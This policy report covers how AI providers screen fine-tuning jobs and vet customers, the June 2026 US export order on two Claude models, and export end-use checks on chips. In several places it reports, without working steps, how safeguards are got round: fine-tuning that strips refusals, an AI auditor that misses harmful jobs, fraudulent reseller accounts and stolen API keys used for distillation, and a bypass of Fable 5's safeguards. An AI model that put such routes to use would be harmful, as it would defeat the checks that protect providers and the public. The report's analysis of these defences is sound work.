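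Another problem with testing models on Tinker is that a single pass mark, like those OpenAI uses for its own models, could fail some open-weight models before a customer had changed anything. On StrongREJECT, a common set of harmful requests, the unmodified Inkling had a refusal score of 98.6%, and the five other open-weight models in Thinking Machines Lab's comparison scored between 98.5% and 99.8%. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a harder test, Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 36.0%. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives 71.6% for the smaller model. A service with dozens of base models would do better to compare each fine-tuned model with its own original.

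### After the download

The AI auditor in the experiment by Egler and colleagues missed about four in ten harmful jobs at its best setting. A provider that keeps the model can still catch the missed jobs when the customer starts asking for harmful things, and can then switch the model off. Once the customer has downloaded the model, the provider loses that chance. If it discovers the problem later, it can close the account, but that won't affect the downloaded model. Checks before download therefore matter more at Tinker than at OpenAI, though Tinker's design makes several of them harder.

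A provider could respond with a stricter threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. It isn't obvious that this would be worthwhile, because the base models are public and a customer whom Tinker turns away can train the same model on rented processors or turn to a competing service. The documentation of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, describes a training service called Loops with almost the same operations as Tinker's, including one that downloads a saved model to the customer's directory. Microsoft's Programmed Training works in a similar way.

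Tinker can withhold only convenience, but that has some value when the model is large. Running Inkling at full precision takes at least two terabytes of processor memory, for example 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and a compressed version still needs 600 gigabytes. Few individuals own such equipment, so someone who downloads a fine-tuned Inkling will probably have to rent machines or pay another company to run it, and that company could do its own monitoring. Screening at Tinker is therefore most likely to stop people with little money or expertise who want a very large model. It would barely delay a well-funded group or anyone content with a small model.

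Withholding the download achieves more when the base model isn't public yet. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) noted in July that Thinking Machines might not release the weights of all its later models. In November the company took a middle course. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could fine-tune the new model on Tinker from 5 November but could not download the results until the company released the weights, which it planned to do the following week, after outside safety testing. Until then, the company could monitor every fine-tuned copy and withdraw it. A week is too short to learn much about misuse, but the same arrangement could last for months with a more dangerous model.

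Honest customers who download their model lose any filters the provider runs. The model card advises developers to test Inkling for their own purpose and to add content filters and monitoring, but a firm that doesn't know its training has weakened the model's refusals may see no reason to do so. Thinking Machines could run a short test at download that compares the model before and after training. It could give the customer the result without blocking anything, so a false alarm would take the customer only a few minutes to read.

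## Verifying customers, and what fake accounts show about it

Customer vetting can establish who wants a fine-tuned model and why, which inspecting a training file cannot do. So far, AI companies do their most thorough vetting on security professionals who want to use a model with fewer refusals, and ask much less of customers who want to train one. OpenAI and Anthropic both run vetting programmes for these professionals. Anthropic has also published some of the most detailed evidence of how account checks fail, reporting in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had been using Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

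### What a provider can find out about a customer

A provider may want to know whether a customer is a real person or firm, whether it is barred, and whether its purpose is legitimate. Each question requires a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the customer real? | Physical government ID, live selfie, business registration number | Whether someone else will use the account |
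| Is the customer barred? | Address, country that issued the ID, legal and risk screening | Whether the customer is acting for someone who is barred |
| Is the purpose legitimate? | Description of the work, professional certificates, test reports, client references | Whether the customer will stick to that purpose |

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, compares such vetting to banks' checks against financial crime. In its example, an AI company might reasonably let a genuine security firm use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's systems so that the bank can fix them, but it should not give the same access to an unknown entity in North Korea, even though the two could send identical requests.

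A false identity also undermines the other answers. If a provider accepts a false identity, it will check the wrong name when screening for barred customers and then assess a made-up purpose.

### OpenAI's check on organisations

OpenAI introduced organisation verification for customers of its paid interface in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name, address, and tax or registration number, or describe its activities or intended use. OpenAI may compare this information with official records and screen the business for compliance and risk. For an identity check, a person photographs a physical ID from a supported country and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Verification can unlock certain models and features, although some require a separate review.

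This is reasonable evidence that a customer exists, but OpenAI doesn't describe how it would test a customer's stated use. Litan, an analyst who spoke to IT Brew (2025) when the check was new, pointed out that the check verifies an organisation and not its individual users.

Of the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, only organisation verification is known to have been applied to fine-tuning. In 2025, OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model only to verified organisations, as McKay reported on the website Maginative. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, announced at the same time, was open to every paying customer. This difference would be odd as a safety measure, because supervised fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. OpenAI also required verification for o3, a related model, so the rule may have depended on the model rather than the training method.

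The rule now has little left to govern, since OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned copies of o4-mini to shut down in October 2026.

### Trusted access for security work

Security professionals often need help that a model's safeguards block. For example, they may have to write code that exploits a security flaw to prove that the flaw is real. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) announced a pilot programme, now called Daybreak, to give vetted defenders freer use of its models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the company's equivalent, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

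| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and fixing vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
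| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

A firm applying to OpenAI fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-checking company, then contacts it to confirm the business's details. According to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI also checks whether the firm is eligible and suitable. After approval, access stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects.

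Customers with Blue approval get fewer refusals from models such as GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI requires Red approval for fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. Red approval also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, the specialist model that OpenAI trained itself. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval.

Anthropic asks for the most detailed evidence of purpose. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) must name its leader, prove the company has a security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certificates, public evidence of its work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

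An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also from October 2026, is unusually explicit about who may be refused. An organisation may be ineligible if its main business isn't defensive or if Anthropic can't confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every top-tier application with the US government. A US order of June 2026 went further and made nationality a condition of access to two Claude models.

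Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. By default, people review what its software flags. Its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay in place. OpenAI treats data retention as a separate matter from approval, but it can still block or refuse requests from approved customers. Its business terms allow it to suspend access whenever it thinks this is necessary. OpenAI says it does not expect the vetting to prevent all misuse.

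Neither company's description of its security programme mentions fine-tuning. The programmes govern the use of models whose weights the provider has set. The omission matters because customers can also get fewer refusals, which is what the programmes offer, by fine-tuning a model. OpenAI now asks individuals who want fewer refusals on security questions to provide a government ID and use a physical security key. For years it let paying customers submit supervised fine-tuning jobs that could weaken refusals on every subject, and relied on its data screen and its test of the finished model.

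### The 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, over 13 million of them for MiniMax, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 150,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so these customers were barred regardless of their purpose. They gained access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts.

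The totals average roughly 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic noticed the campaigns by looking across accounts. It found large numbers of very similar requests, concentrated on the abilities most useful for training a rival model, such as coding and using software tools. Some accounts also shared payment methods or synchronized their requests. Anthropic then used network addresses, technical records of the requests and information from other companies to identify who was behind the campaigns. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

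The accused companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations, and TechRadar reported a denial by the Chinese Embassy in Washington. Lawfare noted that OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, reported distillation attacks that February. Google described a case involving 100,000 queries. In September, three US security agencies, including the NSA, issued a joint warning about such campaigns. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that the companies had spread their activity across several providers and intermediaries, and advised US developers to get better at detecting unusual accounts and patterns of use.

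The 24,000 accounts show that ordinary sign-up failed on a large scale. Anthropic said that fraudsters had most often exploited its arrangements for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification for all three. The episode isn't evidence that passport checks don't work, because Anthropic hasn't said which checks the accounts had passed, and TechRadar reported the introduction of its ID checks only in April 2026.

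The methods that caught the distillers would be less useful against harmful fine-tuning. Copying a model's abilities takes a great many requests, which leave a pattern, but Qi and colleagues needed only one account and ten examples to remove a model's safeguards. A provider that sells fine-tuning has more reason to check customers at the start, because it may never see enough activity to become suspicious later.

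### Resellers, stolen keys and a criminal with bug bounties

In September 2026, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarised new accusations from Anthropic that seven companies had distilled Claude. One operation, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the total for all three companies in February. The operations used fraudulent accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider).

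Anthropic also said that some companies had passed their own users' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reported that the practice had exposed sensitive military and government data. These requests would be harder to recognise by their content because they come from real people asking ordinary questions.

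Intermediaries are a problem for any identity check, because the provider may correctly identify a reseller and know nothing about the people it serves. According to ASIS International, a US House committee report found that Chinese users and firms kept their access to American models through resellers and other intermediaries after the developers tightened their controls. This may be why both security programmes limit members to internal use by default. Anthropic requires separate approval before a member uses its access to serve clients.

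Other cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved real customers' accounts. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Checking the account holder's papers would have found nothing wrong, because it was a genuine business.

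Another attacker claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security holes, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. If true, this is a hard case for purpose checks, because bug bounty hunters can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier as independent researchers, and this one could have shown a real record of paid work.

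Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of distillation. This isn't much evidence that vetting customers works, because Anthropic credits the safeguards on those models, and hostile users may have found older models easier to get or good enough for their purposes.

### Delays, documents and wrong refusals

Honest customers bear most of the burden of vetting. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for the top tier. While they wait, applicants can keep using the ordinary models, and those who qualify for a lower tier get access to it.

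Small firms must provide more evidence. A testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar credential can still apply for Red Team Access, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference or redacted document from its work. New companies and consultants who work alone can't meet these conditions. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier at either company, regardless of skill, although OpenAI has made some exceptions.

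OpenAI says that Daybreak isn't available in some regions and that it can't approve accounts there. It also requires individual members to have a paid plan and a physical security key of a type it accepts.

Verification sometimes goes wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue members after what it called a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that it would restore their access. On OpenAI's forum, a customer in *Requesting Staff Assistance* said their verification had failed because software misread the language of a document. OpenAI's support staff replied that the system allowed no second attempt and that they couldn't reset it.

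The limit on reusing an ID also caused trouble. *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* describes a customer who had verified a personal account and then couldn't verify a business account that was older than ChatGPT. The advice was to use an ID that had not verified another organisation, or wait 90 days. The limit presumably makes it harder to open many accounts with one passport, but it also penalises people who legitimately run two.

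OpenAI still doesn't let staff overrule a verification result or explain individual decisions, though some customers can now retry or appeal. It says customers who fail keep the access they already have. Anthropic lets people try several times and then ask its staff to look at the problem. Applicants turned down for its security programme can reapply after seven days.

Privacy was an early complaint. In 2025, a developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* objected to giving biometric data to an outside company that might go bankrupt or be hacked. OpenAI generally tells people who ask why they must show ID that its compliance and security measures require it and that it makes no exceptions. Anthropic is more reassuring. It says in *Identity verification on Claude* that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as to handle an appeal, and doesn't train models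 on them. Keeping the images with Persona reduces the number of copies, but Persona could still go bankrupt or be hacked.

### What vetting could add to a data check

A teacher, a safety researcher and a criminal might all submit the same file of insecure code. Evidence about the customer would help most with jobs like these, where an honest customer is also most likely to set off a false alarm.

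The benefit could be large even if the vetting were mediocre. In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, 10 of them harmful, only about one in 180 of the AI auditor's flags was right, given its detection rate of 56.2% and false positive rate of 1%. Now suppose that vetting clears 90% of the honest customers but is also fooled by three of the ten hostile ones, and that the provider audits only the customers it couldn't clear. (These numbers are invented.) That leaves 7 harmful jobs and about 9,999 harmless ones, and the share of flags that are right becomes

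$$\frac{0.562\times 7}{0.562\times 7+0.01\times 9{,}999}\approx\frac{3.9}{103.9}\approx 3.8\%$$

or about one in 26. The number of honest customers flagged falls from about 1,000 to 100. In exchange, the provider catches about four harmful jobs instead of nearly six, because three hostile customers have talked their way past the audit. A more cautious provider would audit everyone and use the vetting only to decide which flags deserve a closer look.

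Verifying customers properly would be expensive. Anthropic's evidence requirements are better suited to a few thousand security teams than to every business that wants a chatbot to write in its house style. A provider could do a basic identity check on every customer and ask for evidence of purpose only when the data or the finished model raises a concern. That would spare most honest customers the paperwork, and reviewers would know what to ask about.

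Vetting does little to stop someone from hacking an approved customer, so the security programmes add rules to protect the account. OpenAI, for example, requires physical keys. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the ID check connects a real person to the account, while the hardware key protects later logins. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access. A seven-day limit would have cut off the ShinyHunters affiliates, who used a stolen key for three weeks, unless they could also steal its replacement. Anthropic relies partly on members' statements that they have these protections.

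A customer whose aims change is harder to deal with. OpenAI's terms require a business to report any material change to what it said in its application, but a business that has turned to crime is unlikely to do so. The provider has to notice the change from how the customer uses the model, and then withdraw access. If the customer has trained a model on a service such as Tinker and downloaded it, the provider can't see how the model is used or withdraw access to it, so its original judgement of the customer has to remain correct for as long as the model exists.

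## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. The order concerned the use of the models, not fine-tuning, but a fine-tuning service would have much the same trouble applying such a rule.

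### From shutdown to approved lists

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a government licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Anthropic disabled both models within hours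 and left its older ones running.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

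On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the administration had to approve each customer, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says that the government had asked for a limited preview and that OpenAI had told it who was taking part. OpenAI added that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

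The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on both Claude models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began opening GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
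| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US institutions | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| 9 July | General public | Approved organisations, with wider access under discussion | General public |

Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 after 30 June, but it was still working with the government on which other partners should get access. Evidently, a provider can keep using a government-approved list after the legal requirement ends.

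### The dispute over the safeguards

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case, as told by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in the June letter, cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

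Anthropic replied on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It also objected that recalling a model over one narrow finding "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" if the government applied the same standard to every company.

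Anthropic later tested the claim about other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the right comparison, because a bypass adds little danger if it yields only what people can get elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the tests covered only what the researchers' method had produced, when it might be able to produce more.

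Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at that centre have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were a weak reason for a worldwide ban.

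Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge, because the administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. A grudge is less convincing as a full explanation because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also limited two weeks later, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. However, it causes more false alarms when Fable 5 users do ordinary coding and debugging.

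### How using a model could count as an export

The US Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover goods and also "technology", which roughly means the information required to develop, produce or use an item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a California firm shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats the firm as having sent them to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

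Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually concerning particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Kessler said these letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application involves.

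The main legal doubt is whether a person who uses a hosted model receives any technology. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the provider's machines. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. It had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, as Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Those opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June.

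The government could argue that the order covers the models' weights, which Rozenshtein thinks fit export law most clearly because they are the technology itself. However, a control on weights alone wouldn't have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. The government could also argue that some of the models' answers are themselves technology, for instance if they contain information necessary to build tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers.

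Commerce could also argue that access amounts to release because a rival can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can do that with much effort, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code. The comparison may favor Anthropic a little too much, given the distillation campaigns the company has reported. But those campaigns took at least many thousands of requests, and the order applied from a foreign user's first request.

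The order's breadth was a separate problem. One of the two powers Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer. The other power, over emerging technologies essential to national security, had apparently never been used before.

A court might have settled these questions. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a litigation-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the US on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

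### What Anthropic would have had to know

To obey the order without shutting everyone out, Anthropic needed to know the citizenship or residency status of everyone making a request. It said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a provider typically has an e-mail address, an internet address and whatever the customer typed into a form. An internet address suggests where someone is, though a commercial VPN can disguise that, but it doesn't show whether an engineer in San Francisco is a foreign national.

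The ID checks that OpenAI and Anthropic use on some customers would only partly fill the gap. A passport shows citizenship, but lawful permanent residents of the United States have foreign passports and were still allowed to use the models. Most driving licences don't show citizenship. Anthropic would have needed immigration documents from many people who were entitled to access.

Business accounts are even harder to check. If a US software firm builds Claude into a coding tool for its staff, one of whom is a Canadian on a work visa, Anthropic sees requests from a single US account and can't tell which are the Canadian's. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for this kind of indirect access by employees, contractors and affiliates, including through automated agents that pass requests to a model. In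 practice, the provider would have to trust each business customer to check its own people. Neither the provider nor the customer could stop an American user from forwarding the answers to someone abroad.

Without this information, a provider can either guess which customers are foreign nationals or block everyone, and criminal penalties make guessing unattractive. Anthropic's shutdown stopped every foreign national from using the two models, but it also cut off every American.

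The second letter made the problem manageable because Anthropic now had to know only whether an organisation was on the list, and could ignore the nationality of its employees. This also helps explain why the more dangerous model, Mythos 5, came back first. Fable 5 was open to the public, but Mythos 5 had a small number of known users, so officials could review them one by one and Anthropic could keep serving some of them.

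Small firms and foreign customers had no obvious way onto the list, and allied governments complained about depending on decisions in Washington. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies with "No law. No process. No oversight." Listing an organisation also doesn't control whom it works with. Semafor reported that US officials had worried about the links to China of an earlier Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

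Nationality was a poor indicator of the danger Lutnick described. Nearly all foreign nationals have no connection to military intelligence, and an intelligence service could still get access through a reseller, a stolen API key or a willing American.

### What a similar order would mean for fine-tuning

If the government applied the same theory to a model that customers can fine-tune, the provider would presumably have to check both the people who train the model and the people who use the result. The people who train it are easier to check because the provider can ask for documents before it starts a job. But if the customer puts the fine-tuned model in a chatbot, its users may be the public, and the provider would know no more about them than Anthropic knew about Fable 5's users.

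The main objection to the June order would largely disappear for a service that lets customers download their models, because handing weights to a foreign customer transfers the technology itself. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, which would probably protect services that tune open-weight models, at least for the original weights. The exemption would not protect a provider that let foreign customers download a fine-tuned version of a model whose weights are secret.

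The Biden administration had anticipated this case in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations on the control list. It also warned cloud companies about helping certain foreign-owned customers train such a model. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the concern was that a US cloud company might train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign firm and then transfer the weights to it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

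### Rules and bills up to December 2026

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The rescinding rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and covers access to chips rather than models. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to companies whose parent is based in one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details, including a threshold that one customer's fine-tuning job would fall far below on its own.

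This rule avoids both of the June order's main difficulties. The licence covers the export of a physical chip, so BIS doesn't have to argue that remote use is an export. The rule also depends on where a company and its ultimate owner have their headquarters, which a data centre can investigate before signing a contract, rather than on the nationality of every person who logs in.

Congress has considered giving BIS direct power over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) has sponsors from both parties. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) was still urging Congress to add the measure to the annual defence bill. The measure's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief in favour of the bill, argues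 that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill concerns remote access to items that export law already controls, so BIS might still have to establish that a particular model is one of them.

The administration handles new model releases under an executive order from early June 2026. Under this voluntary arrangement, developers give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary process, which makes the arrangement less voluntary than it sounds.

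## End-use checks on exported AI chips

The US government was inspecting foreign buyers long before AI companies began vetting their customers. An end-use check establishes whether the declared user has the exported item and is using it for the declared purpose. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and end-use checks are one of its main ways of finding out whether buyers in other countries pass the chips on. The comparison with fine-tuning is useful because chip exporters and companies that offer fine-tuning both depend on what customers declare. The government also publishes figures on its checks, unlike OpenAI and Microsoft.

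### From licence application to site visit

A company that wants to export a controlled chip normally applies for a licence from BIS, the export control agency. BIS screens the application against internal watch lists, and the departments of Defense, Energy and State help review it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The exporter must often also obtain an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares what the item is for. At this point, most of the information in the file comes from the exporter and the buyer, who both want the sale to go ahead.

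BIS can check a buyer's claims in person. In a pre-licence check, an official visits before anything ships to confirm that the buyer exists and is a plausible user. In a post-shipment verification, an official checks on site whether the goods arrived and how the buyer is using them.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May, describes how a check proceeds. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for a risky shipment, then notifies the foreign company or its government that a check is coming. An export control officer visits the site, collects evidence and writes a trip report. A supervisor decides on one of three ratings:

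- **Favorable:** the buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations.
- **Unfavorable:** there are signs of a breach, such as goods that have gone to someone else.
- **Unverified:** the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or the officer couldn't find the business.

After a bad rating, BIS is supposed to put the buyer on its internal Watch List, which flags future licence applications involving the buyer for closer scrutiny. BIS can also add the buyer to its public Unverified List of foreign parties it could not confirm as genuine.

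The Entity List is stricter. Exporters need a licence to supply the companies on it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now grants very few. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), BIS granted 16 new licences for these companies in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration.

### Few visits, and results that go unused

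BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Of these, 1,786 took place after the goods had shipped, too late to block the export. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, although BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025.

Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS told the auditors that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 it had only 11 export control officers and one analyst in 10 locations, plus two agents who travelled from the United States. It later asked Congress for 18 more officers and almost 200 enforcement agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (2025). Congress has since provided money for more officers.

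The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. In a review of firearms exports, GAO also found a conflict of interest. Commerce staff who promote US exports might introduce an American firm to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor for BIS.

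| Programme | Period (fiscal years) | Checks | Bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, worldwide | 2025 | 1,840 completed | Not stated |
| BIS, related to Russia and Belarus | 2022–2023 | 676 conducted | 5.6% unfavorable, 13.9% unverified |
| BIS, China and Hong Kong | 2024 | 174 approved | Not stated |
| State Department, arms exports | 2025 | More than 350 closed | 27% unfavorable |

There were almost 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong that year, so the 174 checks amount to about one for every 10,000 exports. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the May audit because most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and many, such as farm products, pose no security risk. That is a fair objection, and the share of sensitive exports that BIS checks must be higher. But according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an agreement with China also limits BIS's ability to inspect on its own terms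 and schedule, and a key House lawmaker wants it renegotiated.

BIS approved 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five years. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which followed in June, found that 99 were still open in BIS's system and that 23 of those had never taken place. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, a specialist had not put buyers with bad results on the Watch List. BIS's choice of denominator doesn't explain these failures. BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of it.

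The May audit found similar gaps. Of 157 checks the auditors examined, 111 had no supporting documents in the central system, and nobody could find any documents for seven of these. One buyer went onto the Watch List 706 days after BIS closed the check.

The State Department has its own programme for checking arms exports, called Blue Lantern. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that it began more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025. The share of unfavorable results was 27%, down from more than one third the year before. The most common reason for an unfavorable result was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases.

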